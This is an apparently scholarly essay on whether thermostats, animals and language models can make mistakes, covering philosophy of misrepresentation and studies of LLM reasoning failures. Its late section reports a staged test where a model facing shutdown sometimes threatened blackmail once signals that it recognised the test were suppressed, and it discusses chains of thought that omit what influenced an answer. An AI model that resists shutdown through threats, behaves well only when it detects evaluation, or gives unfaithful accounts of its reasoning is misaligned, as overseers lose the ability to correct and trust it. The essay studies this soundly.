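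But a person can make a mistake without reasoning her way to it. Brandom describes an expert who can usually tell Toltec from Aztec pottery at a glance. She cannot say how she does it and doesn't trust her impressions until she has done microscopic and chemical tests. Brandom accepts that she forms beliefs by looking, and even that they can amount to knowledge. If her first impression of a fragment is wrong, she has made a mistake that involved no inference.

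He doubts that all the beliefs in a community could be like this. If nobody ever gave reasons, nobody could tell a reliable report from an unreliable one. The members might respond to their surroundings as regularly as measuring instruments do, but they could not rely on one another's responses, because they would never draw conclusions from them.

Brandom's account therefore supports the claim that only reasoners make mistakes, but not that every mistake is bad reasoning. On his view, someone who says a language model made a mistake grants that the model can reason, but not that it reasoned in that case.

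### Dretske and Millikan on misrepresentation

Dretske began with signals that cannot be false. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he argued that a signal carries information about the condition at its source on which it lawfully depends. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if smoke occurs only where there is a fire. If smoke can also come from a theatre's smoke machine, it carries only the information that there is a fire or a smoke machine.

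This creates a problem for anyone who wants to explain error. Suppose a doorbell rings when somebody presses the button, but also when damp makes two wires touch. One damp night it rings although nobody is there. If the ringing means that somebody pressed the button, it is a false signal. But since either event makes the bell ring, one could equally say that it means "somebody pressed the button or damp made the wires touch", and then it is true. Any false signal can be turned into a true one in this way, by adding its cause to its meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

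In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske explained how a doorbell can misrepresent by appealing to its function. As Feser (2010) explains, people take even a faulty bell's ringing to mean that somebody has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal this. But the bell has this function only because people gave it one. If all functions were like this, misrepresentation would always depend on people's decisions about what things are for, and our own thoughts could not depend on such decisions. Dretske therefore looked for functions that a system has without people assigning them.

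Some marine bacteria may be able to make mistakes without having beliefs or reasons. They contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. The magnetosomes seem to have misled the bacteria in this case, even though nobody assigned the magnetosomes a function.

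However, the disjunction problem arises again here. The magnetosome was wrong if its job is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but right if its job is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. In the second case, the bacteria died because they followed an accurate signal.

Millikan solves this problem by looking at whatever uses the signal. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, this approach explains why the magnetosome indicates the direction away from oxygen rather than north. Swimming along the magnetic field helped earlier bacteria only when it took them away from oxygen, so the rest of the bacterium needs the signal to correspond to that direction.

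David Papineau applies the same idea to monkeys in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one alarm call, which suits leopards. They look up at a second call, which suits eagles, and down at a third, which suits snakes. Papineau holds that a call is true if the listeners' response would help them survive in the circumstances. A leopard call is false when there is no leopard, even if none of the monkeys has reasoned about anything.

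Davidson discusses very similar monkeys in "The Emergence of Thought", another essay in his collection, and denies that their behaviour comes from beliefs. He and Papineau can both be right, because a call might be false without expressing a false belief. In a footnote, Brandom makes the related criticism that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's are weakest at distinguishing beliefs from other states that indicate something.

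Dretske thought that learning could make a brain state capable of misrepresenting something. Suppose a dog learns that the rattle of a certain tin comes before food. The rattle puts the dog's brain into a state C, which now makes the dog run to the kitchen because C used to occur when food was coming. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarizes the account, C has thereby acquired the function of indicating food, and because it also shapes the dog's behavior, it is a belief or at least a "proto-belief". If someone fills the tin with nails and rattles it, C misrepresents the situation because no food is coming.

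Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that the appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation. The dog example illustrates the difficulty. The tin never contained nails while the dog was learning, so the dog's training fits "food is coming" and "someone is rattling the tin" equally well. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that the failure points towards a better theory. By contrast, L'Hôte (2009) regards the ability to explain misrepresentation as the main advantage of theories that appeal to evolutionary function. A blogger later asked in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* whether anyone had solved the disjunction problem. Three philosophers with connections to Rutgers University had told him that nobody had, but he thought that Dretske, Millikan and others had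 made important progress.

Brandom's account suggests another solution. A woman who hears the bell and says that somebody is at the door will take it back when she opens the door and sees nobody, which the doorbell cannot do. Her retraction shows that she did not mean "somebody is at the door or the wires are touching", since that would still be true. So reasons can help explain why a person's claim has a narrow content, and this is a better argument for Davidson and Brandom than merely observing that thermostats don't think. It doesn't show that only reasons can do this, because Millikan's appeal to the signal's user also gives the magnetosome a narrow content.

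### Anscombe's shopping list

There are two kinds of error, which differ in what has to change to correct them. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the wife's list says "butter" and the man buys margarine, he cannot correct the error by changing the word on the list, because the error is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the error is in the record, and the detective should change the word.

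The thermostat's setting works like the wife's list. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the heating should warm the room. The thermostat's reading works like the detective's list, so if sunlight on the sensor makes the reading too high, the reading should change. The heating can only change the room, so a thermostat can correct its "performance" but not its "record".

Some signals both describe a situation and direct behavior. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the slap indicates danger and sends other beavers to safety. If there is no danger, the slap is wrong as a description. If there is danger and another beaver stays where it is, the error is in that beaver's behavior.

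A supermarket till may print "butter" on the receipt for a tub of margarine, and a warehouse robot may put margarine into an order for butter. Neither error requires a belief. Anscombe's shopper, by contrast, can go wrong in two ways. He may buy the wrong tub because he falsely believes it contains butter, or he may know which tub he wants and pick up the one next to it, which is a slip in James Reason's sense. Someone who says only that the purchase was wrong hasn't claimed that either of these happened.

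### The evidence from infants and animals

If Davidson is right that beliefs require language, infants and animals never make mistakes of their own. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), tests his argument against experiments with both. She thinks the argument seems convincing only because "the concept of a belief" can mean several things, and she examines three of these meanings.

In the most demanding sense, a creature has the concept of belief only if it can pass a false-belief test. In a common version, a child sees a puppet put a sweet in a box and leave. Someone then moves the sweet, and the experimenter asks where the puppet will look for it. Most developmental psychologists think that children cannot pass such tests until about age four. But two-year-olds plainly have beliefs and express them, for instance by saying that the ball is under the bed. If the psychologists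 are right, a child can have beliefs without having the concept of belief in this sense, and Davidson's first step is false.

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon devised a nonverbal test whose results suggest that 15-month-old infants already understand false beliefs. If these infants have the concept of belief before they have much language, then Davidson's second step, that having this concept requires language, is false. So whichever group of psychologists is right, one of his two steps is false.

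In the least demanding sense, having the concept means only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks Davidson had this sense in mind, because Davidson treats surprise as the sign of having the concept. Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen and then put a second toy there. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys, which never learn to speak, also look longer at unexpected outcomes. Roskies concludes that surprise does not require language.

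The remaining sense is the ability to attribute states of mind to others. In an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues, subordinate chimpanzees (Roskies calls them rhesus monkeys) approached food near a dominant male only when he could not see the food. This suggests that they can tell what another animal can see. Roskies admits there is no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs to others, as opposed to simpler states.

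Her criticism of the second step is convincing. Davidson conceded that he had no proof of this step. If surprise is the test, infants seem to pass it before they can talk. She also points out that two creatures could compare their responses by acting together, without speech.

The looking-time experiments are less decisive about the first step. Davidson distinguishes being surprised from being startled, and an infant that looks longer may only be startled. Roskies replies that the infant must compare what it expected with what it sees and give priority to what it sees, and that this is essentially what it takes to recognize the difference between belief and reality. But a car's navigation system also makes this kind of comparison. In a tunnel it estimates the car's position from its speed, and when the satellite signal returns, it checks the estimate against the signal and corrects it. Few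 people would say that the system understands that its estimate was false. If the comparison is enough to show that infants have the concept of a belief, it seems to be enough for the navigation system too, and if it isn't enough, longer looking doesn't show that infants have the concept.

Roskies does not claim to have proved that animals have beliefs, and she mentions work, unpublished at the time, in which the psychologist Susan Carey questions how to interpret some of the experiments. The part of Davidson's argument that still holds is his distinction between a mistake that only an observer can recognize and one that the creature itself could recognize. He gave no good reason to think that only speakers can make the second kind.

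### A language model that takes back its answer

Language models are in the opposite situation to Davidson's dog, because they produce fluent sentences but may have no beliefs. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. When the user asks whether it is sure, the model replies that it was mistaken and that the capital is Canberra. The model appears to recognize its own mistake, which the dog and the doorbell cannot do.

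In Anscombe's terms, the model has corrected a record. When a model can also act, it is important to check what the correction covers. If a user asks for a Tuesday flight, and the model books one for Wednesday but reports that it is for Tuesday, both the booking and the report are wrong. An apology that gives the flight's actual date corrects the report, but the user still has a ticket for the wrong day.

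On Dretske's and Millikan's accounts, whether "Sydney" was a misrepresentation depends on whether the answer, or some state of the network behind it, has the function of indicating what the capital is, not on the retraction. Training that rewards right answers resembles what happens to the dog with the tin, since it strengthens a state's influence on the output because that state accompanied right answers. People choose the rewards, but the owner also chooses when to feed the dog, and Dretske would still say the dog's state has a function of its own. A more serious difference is that the dog needs food and the model doesn't need anything. Someone who thinks a system's own functions must come from its needs will say the model has only the functions people assign to it, as a doorbell does.

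The disjunction problem is also harder to solve in the model's case. The function of its answer might be to indicate what the capital is, what texts usually say it is, or what raters will accept. These nearly always coincide, so training does little to separate them. If the function is to indicate how texts usually continue, "Sydney" may have been accurate, because many people make that error in writing. The apology may have been accurate too, since people often apologize when someone questions what they said. Anyone who uses Dretske's account to say that the model misrepresented the capital must first explain why the answer was about Australia rather than texts.

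Davidson left open whether computers' origin is all that prevents them from being rational, but he did not think that producing the right words was enough. One could train a mouse with suitable vocal cords to say "cheese", he wrote, but the word would mean nothing to the mouse. On his account, the words "I was mistaken" express a recognition of error only if they belong to a large pattern of connected beliefs. Those beliefs get their content from the speaker's responses to things that other speakers also respond to. A model trained only on text has never looked at a table together with someone who called it a table. Models that also process images and sound come closer to sharing responses in this way, but Davidson did not specify in his essays how much of this is required.

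The requirement that beliefs be connected is easier to test. If the model had earlier advised the user to visit Parliament in Sydney, it should change that advice after the retraction without a reminder. If it still recommends Sydney, the retraction changed little beyond one sentence.

The retraction seems most significant on Brandom's account, because withdrawing a claim under challenge is part of giving and asking for reasons. A parrot doesn't withdraw claims when challenged. But a model might withdraw an answer because the user questioned it, not because the answer was wrong. One can test this by questioning its true answers too, and comparing how often it withdraws true and false ones.

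| The model withdraws | True answers withdrawn | False answers withdrawn | Share of the remaining answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of its answers, whether true or false | 56 | 24 | 14 of 20, or 70% |
| 10% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones | 7 | 24 | 63 of 69, or 91% |

In the first case, the model's retractions don't indicate which answers were wrong. The second model does much better, but it might still be responding to something other than reasons, such as how uncertain its first answer was. To test this, one could vary the user's objection. "Parliament meets in Canberra" is a reason to withdraw "Sydney", while "I have a cousin in Canberra" is not. A model that is equally likely to withdraw its answer after either objection is not treating the objection as a reason.

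A model that always gives way may register only that the user disagrees. Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, argues that one can be aware that people's beliefs differ without understanding what it is for a belief to be false. He compares this to following a map to the right place without being able to explain that it works because it represents the town. Similarly, a model could adjust to the difference between its answer and the user's opinion without treating either as false. Davidson and Brandom would then say that "Sydney" was false but was not the model's own mistake. Millikan could still say that the model had misrepresented the capital, if the answer's function was to indicate the capital.

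## When is an AI error an error of reasoning?

Many false answers from language models have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 could not have worked out Adam Kalai's birthday, because it had no facts from which the date follows. Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is different, because the word contains all the information needed to count them. A model that gets such a problem wrong may have reasoned badly or not at all. Researchers disagree about how to tell which, partly because they disagree about what reasoning is.

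### What researchers call a reasoning failure

Song, Han and Goodman's survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines a reasoning failure as a model response that diverges significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". It describes human reasoning as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. It divides this ability into embodied reasoning, which depends on physical interaction with the surroundings, and non-embodied reasoning, which is either informal, like everyday intuitive judgement, or formal, like logic and mathematics.

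The survey divides failures into three classes. Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture and affect many tasks, as when earlier information in a text interferes with a later update. Application-specific limitations affect one domain, such as working out what other people believe. Robustness issues are inconsistencies in which a small change to the wording of a question changes the answer. The classes overlap, and cognitive biases are in both the fundamental and the robustness class.

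Song and colleagues say they do not aim to settle whether models use a human-like reasoning procedure. But they open the survey by crediting the models with "remarkable reasoning capabilities", so they assume, at least in their wording, that models reason. As support, they cite the models' results on reasoning tasks, but they don't argue that reasoning produced those results. Their definition of failure doesn't need the assumption, because it concerns only responses. Taken literally, it even covers the false birthday. In the survey, "reasoning failure" means a bad result, usually on a certain type of task.

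Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, object to judging reasoning by results. A reasoning zombie, in their terminology, is a system that behaves on the surface like a reasoner but has no valid reasoning process inside. They think that imperfect ones already exist, though they don't try to settle whether current models are among them. They define reasoning as selecting rules and applying them to prior beliefs and current evidence, in order to update the beliefs. If B is the set of beliefs, E the evidence and r a rule, each step has the form

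B(t + 1) = r(B(t), E(t + 1))

A step is valid only if it applies a rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". It is also sound if the beliefs, the evidence and the rule are true. Whatever lacks validity is not reasoning, though it may be a useful emulation. Lawrence and Maasch defended the same definition at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, in the slides *What is AI reasoning?*

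Lawrence and Maasch's definition of reasoning has odd consequences for errors. Suppose a pupil thinks that if rain makes streets wet, a wet street proves that it has rained. If she applies this bad rule exactly, her reasoning is valid in their sense, though not sound. Another pupil knows how to add fractions but drops a term, and under the definition his step doesn't count as reasoning. In James Reason's terms, her error is a mistake and his is a slip, so the definition allows for mistakes in reasoning but not slips. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about people, but if a pupil's slip doesn't show that he wasn't reasoning, it is hard to see why a machine's slip should.

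The definition also seems to count a thermostat as reasoning. A thermostat with a half-degree margin applies a fixed rule exactly, combining its previous state (heating on or off) with new evidence (the temperature). Even McCarthy said that thermostats don't reason. Lawrence and Maasch acknowledge that their definition is broad. Their more useful point is that a right answer doesn't reveal the process behind it, and the same is true of a wrong one.

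Other definitions are looser. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) quotes an earlier survey that defines reasoning as logical and systematic thinking and later recognizes an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense. The paper objects that the meaning of the word "is not clear at all". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the principles of reasoning can be enough to count as reasoning. People follow learned routines without fully understanding them, and the paper holds that language models do something similar, although the results are brittle and include errors of common sense.

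Some philosophers treat frequent errors as evidence that language models don't think. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) examines an argument by Stoljar and Zhang, who hold that if a language model thinks, most of its inferences are correct, but that its inferences, if it made any, would be incorrect. They conclude that language models don't think. The paper objects that Stoljar and Zhang mostly explain why one need not reject the first premise, which is not a reason to accept it. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may regularly draw wrong conclusions and still be reasoning.

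A better definition therefore allows for bad reasoning. If reasoning means reaching a conclusion by steps that depend on the content of the premises, the steps can depend on that content in the wrong way. By this definition, a conspiracy theorist reasons, because different evidence would have led him to a different wrong conclusion.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do under particular conditions. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s, when he separated knowledge of a language from its use. Fluent speakers get lost in long sentences, but nobody concludes that they don't know the grammar. Similarly, a pupil who writes 54 for 7 × 8 may be unable to multiply or may have been distracted, and the teacher has to set more sums to find out which.

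The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argues that different scores are evidence of different competence only if both worked under comparable constraints. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two biases in judging language models. One is overlooking obstacles, such as unclear instructions or a limit on answer length, that can keep a competent model from succeeding. The other is denying that a model is competent merely because its method differs from the human one.

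Right answers are ambiguous too, since a model may have memorized them or used a shortcut that works only on familiar problems. Even a real lack of competence at some task doesn't show that a model cannot reason, just as a beginner who cannot win at chess still thinks about the moves.

### Why models failed at the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, one has to move the upper n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the others on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

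M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs take 7 moves, 10 discs take 1,023 and 15 discs take 32,767. The method stays the same throughout.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used this puzzle and three others to test what it calls large reasoning models, language models trained to write a long chain of thought before the answer. The Apple researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart DeepSeek-V3. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

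On easy puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 discs, but with 8 or more, almost none of the solutions it tried in its chain of thought were right. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

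Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures mainly reflect the design of the experiment. Lawsen credits most of the writing to the model Claude Opus. One objection is that long solutions exceed the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, no solution for more than 12 discs would fit.

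Lawsen also points out that even tiny error rates add up in a long answer. The last column of the table applies this to a model that has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right, independently of its other moves.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed for the list of moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
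| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically 0 |

Neither the output limit nor occasional slips explain the results well, although slips could make a model fail at 12 discs even if it knew the method perfectly. The list of moves for 8 discs would have taken up only 4 per cent of the permitted output. If slips occurred at a constant rate, a model that was nearly perfect at 5 discs should also have solved many puzzles with 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error within 50 moves when there were 12 discs, but after more than 100 moves when there were 10. If slips were equally likely at every move, adding discs would not make the first one come sooner.

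Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models decided to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early may explain some incomplete answers, but not illegal moves. Lawsen's explanation also relies on the model's stated reason for stopping, and models' accounts of their own processing are not always reliable.

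In Lawsen's test, several models wrote a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, with very high accuracy and in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen calls the test preliminary because it had too few trials for firm statistics. The results show that a model can fail to list the moves and still produce a correct method. However, the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have remembered it. A puzzle with no published solution would make the test more informative.

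Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about 8 discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, having trouble from 4 discs upwards. They seldom made illegal moves but often went back and forth between the same positions. An output limit can't explain either result, though slips could still have accumulated over the many requests.

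The replication's results were much more favorable to the models on River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles. In it, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs. Lawsen noticed that puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with that boat. A model that correctly said a puzzle was unsolvable would have received no points.

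Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across a river in a boat for four. This puzzle has a simple solution, in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over one pair at a time. But the solution takes almost 200 crossings, so length alone did not make the model fail. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

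The impossible puzzles don't explain all of Apple's results, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair puzzle, which has an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs are rare on the web. If they are right, the model's success depended partly on how familiar the puzzle was, which is a reason to doubt that it worked out its solutions from the rules alone.

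Giving the models the algorithm didn't help. If they had lacked a plan, it should have, so the trouble seems to lie in carrying the plan out. Lawrence and Maasch hold that a model that cannot apply a rule exactly is not reasoning, but a psychologist would call failing to carry out a good plan a slip or a lapse, which happens to people who reason perfectly well. The experiment can't settle which description is right, but it is evidence against the idea that the models simply thought of a bad plan.

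### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

When a model fails a long puzzle, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned poorly or could not sustain its reasoning over many steps. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty with a question that takes one step. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

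The researchers posed the question with four different pairs of numbers, none above 7, and changed nothing else. They asked GPT-4 each version 60 times. It was almost never right with one pair and almost always right with another. The pattern was similar whether the instructions encouraged GPT-4 to think carefully or told it to give only the answer.

To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers also asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in the family. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. The models answered these control questions reliably whatever the numbers were, so they could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on the original question, but on some versions of the problem their accuracy also changed when the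 numbers did.

Accuracy that depends this heavily on the numbers is better evidence about reasoning than a low average score would be. Anyone who understands why the answer is M + 1 for one family can answer for the next, because changing the numbers doesn't make the problem harder. The variation therefore casts doubt on whether even the right answers came from reasoning. For example, a model that just repeated the number of brothers would be right about a family with three brothers and two sisters, where the answer is also three.

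But the result doesn't prove that GPT-4 never reasoned about the problem. According to Song and colleagues, irrelevant features such as the order of information affect the judgement of both people and models. GPT-4 may have followed the family relations in some versions and been misled in others. Still, the swing from almost never to almost always is much larger than one would expect from a person, and GPT-4 clearly had no general method that it applied to every family.

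### Does the chain of thought show how a model got its answer?

Reading a model's chain of thought can show whether it reasoned only if the written steps led to the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and valid if its steps follow from one another. An unfaithful chain of thought can still be valid, as when a student gets an answer from a friend and then writes out a valid proof of it.

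Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader looking for the cause of an error would not have found it in the written argument.

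In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied validity in a setting where a program could check every step. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm, A*, had explored it, and the correct path. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always continues with the one that seems to lie on the shortest route. In a second set of examples, the researchers paired each maze with the search record of a different maze.

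The table shows the results for one type of maze, after training on 500,000 examples.

| What the training examples contained | Test mazes solved | Correct solutions that came with a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| The maze and the path only | 10.0% | Not applicable |
| The correct search record as well | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| The search record of another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

Search records about the wrong maze helped as much as correct ones. On a second, cave-like type of maze they helped far more, with 89 per cent solved compared with 56 per cent for correct records. The records must therefore have improved the answers by some means other than describing a search of the maze being solved. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than correct content, because a mixture of correct and wrong-maze records did worse than either kind alone.

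The researchers then trained the models further with rewards for correct paths, much as developers train reasoning models. The model that had learned from correct records of cave-like mazes went from solving 56 per cent of mazes to solving 89 per cent, but the share of its records that were valid fell from 81 to 43 per cent. A model that gives better answers therefore does not necessarily write better reasoning.

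The experiment is weaker evidence against ordinary chains of thought than it may seem. The checking program rejected a whole record for a single wrong step, and records can run to thousands of tokens, so 97.7 per cent is a high rate. The models with swapped records also learned from examples that made following the record useless, so their success doesn't show that a model with correct records ignores them. Testing that requires altering a model's own steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half the steps hardly reduced accuracy. This doesn't show that the steps are ignored either, since a model may write down more than it needs, as people do.

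Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the maze study, argues more generally with Valmeekam and other colleagues that the text a model writes before its answer should not be called thought (*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, 2025). DeepSeek's developers, for example, were impressed when their model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem. A person who says this has usually just understood something, but according to Kambhampati and colleagues, the only difference at the model's next step is that the text contains one more token.

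They accept that a model answers better when it writes intermediate text, and speculate that this text works like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely. They also mention an experiment in which people were more willing to accept a model's wrong answers after seeing its chain of thought or a summary of it. Their objection is therefore partly practical, because people can put too much trust in text that merely sounds like reasoning.

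The evidence supports their warning against reading a chain of thought as a report of how the model reached its answer. But the model may still have reasoned in computations that never appear in its text, just as a student who gives a made-up account of how she solved a problem may still have solved it by reasoning. One peculiarity of those computations, reported in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), is that a correct final answer can override a model's internal signs that the steps leading to it are invalid.

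*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers check the steps as well as the answer, for instance by verifying the arithmetic or rerunning a model's calls to other programs. This is sensible, since a system that gets the steps right on many unfamiliar problems is unlikely to be relying on a shortcut.

### What the tests say about newer models

The models in the puzzle studies are no longer current. Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or earlier, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Alice study appeared in a journal in January 2026, but the reasoning models it names, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are older. None of this work shows at how many discs a model from 2026 would fail, or whether numbers still affect its answers about Alice's family.

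A fair test of a newer model needs new problems of the same kind, because the old problems and their solutions are now on the web. Nezhurina and colleagues compared how models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on versions of the Alice problem from before and after each model's release, and found signs that the older versions had leaked into the training data. When they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Alice problems, it went from complete failure to strong results.

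Many newer systems can write and run programs, and one that does this for the Tower of Hanoi can print all 32,767 moves for 15 discs without an error. This is a good way to solve the puzzle, and choosing it may take some reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model itself can follow a rule for thousands of steps.

Chains of thought have become harder to study in the most capable systems. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users at most summaries of their leading models' intermediate text. Outside researchers therefore work largely with open models, such as gpt-oss-20b in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, and it is uncertain how far their findings apply to the leading models.

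### Telling bad reasoning from no reasoning

Accuracy can be a misleading sign of whether a system reasons. For example, two systems might answer four versions of the Alice problem. System A leaves Alice out of the count, and system B answers "three" regardless of the question.

| Alice's brothers | Alice's sisters | Right answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
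| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

System B gets half the answers right and system A gets none, but only system A's answers depend on the relevant premise. System A's answers are also always one too low, which is the error one would expect from somebody who understood the family but forgot to include Alice.

System A might still be doing something simpler, such as copying the number before the word "sisters". One way to test this is to say that Alice has four brothers and half as many sisters. A system that only copies numbers will make a different error, while one that works out the number of sisters will again answer "two". Another test is to remind the system that Alice is a girl. If it now adds one, and does so for other families and for a group of friends or colleagues, the original error was probably bad reasoning. If the reminder changes the answer only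 at random, there was probably no reasoning to correct.

Similar checks can separate a lack of competence from poor conditions. If a model solves the Tower of Hanoi once it can record where the discs are, it had the competence to solve the puzzle but had lost track of the discs. Losing track does not explain the errors if the model still makes illegal moves when given a short list of rules and an accurate record of the current position.

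When a model writes out its steps, an experimenter can also change them. Suppose the model writes that there are two girls in the family and answers that the brother has two sisters. The experimenter can replace "two girls" with "three girls" and let the model continue. If the answer changes to three sisters, the written step was part of how the model reached its answer, and the original error was an error in its reasoning. If the answer stays at two whatever the experimenter writes, the mistake in the written step did not cause the wrong answer.

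## Where does the comparison of neural networks with thermostats break down?

Thermostats and language models can both be wrong whether or not they reason, because an error requires only a standard that the output fails to meet. In both, the same working mechanism can produce right and wrong outputs. A thermostat pursues a goal, yet hardly anyone thinks it feels the cold, so saying that a chess program is trying to win isn't saying that it is conscious.

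A heating engineer knows what a thermostat's goal is and what its internal state stands for, because people designed both. Nobody designed the corresponding parts of a neural network, so researchers have to find out by experiment what they are.

### A goal without a dial

A thermostat's dial shows its goal. A neural network has a training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, but using the network doesn't involve this objective. Training keeps weights that score well, and networks that score equally well in training may behave differently on other inputs.

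Suppose a developer trains a network to steer a cleaning robot to its charger, and the charger is under a window in every training room. A network that steers towards windows scores as well as one that steers towards chargers. In a flat where the charger is in the hallway, the robot may then go to the window every time, even though no part of it is broken and the developer chose the right objective.

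Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the consistent part of a system's errors its bias, and divide it in two:

BIAS = BIAS(mesa) + BIAS(spec)

BIAS(mesa) is the average difference between what the system does and what the training objective rewards, for example when the robot goes to the window. BIAS(spec) is the difference between the training objective and what the developers wanted, for example when they want honest answers but reward guessing. A thermostat can go wrong in similar ways. It may settle the room at 23 degrees when the dial is at 20, or someone may set the dial to 26 when they want 20. But the dial controls the thermostat for as long as it runs, while the training objective has no further influence on the network once training stops.

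One therefore has to infer what a network pursues, and its behaviour in tests can mislead. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but as it read the emails, its internal activity contained patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

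The intervention suggests that the model's restraint depended partly on signs that the scenario was staged. It doesn't prove that the model would blackmail anyone in a real office, because the intervention may have disturbed other processing too. A thermostat has no state that could distinguish a laboratory from a house, so an engineer can rely on laboratory tests when installing it in a house.

### How a model can register that it doesn't know

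To explain why a simple thermostat left the heating off, one needs to know the dial setting, the bend of a metal strip and whether the heating was already on. A language model computes thousands of numbers for each token at each of its layers. To explain the model's output, researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something, then alter them to see whether the output changes.

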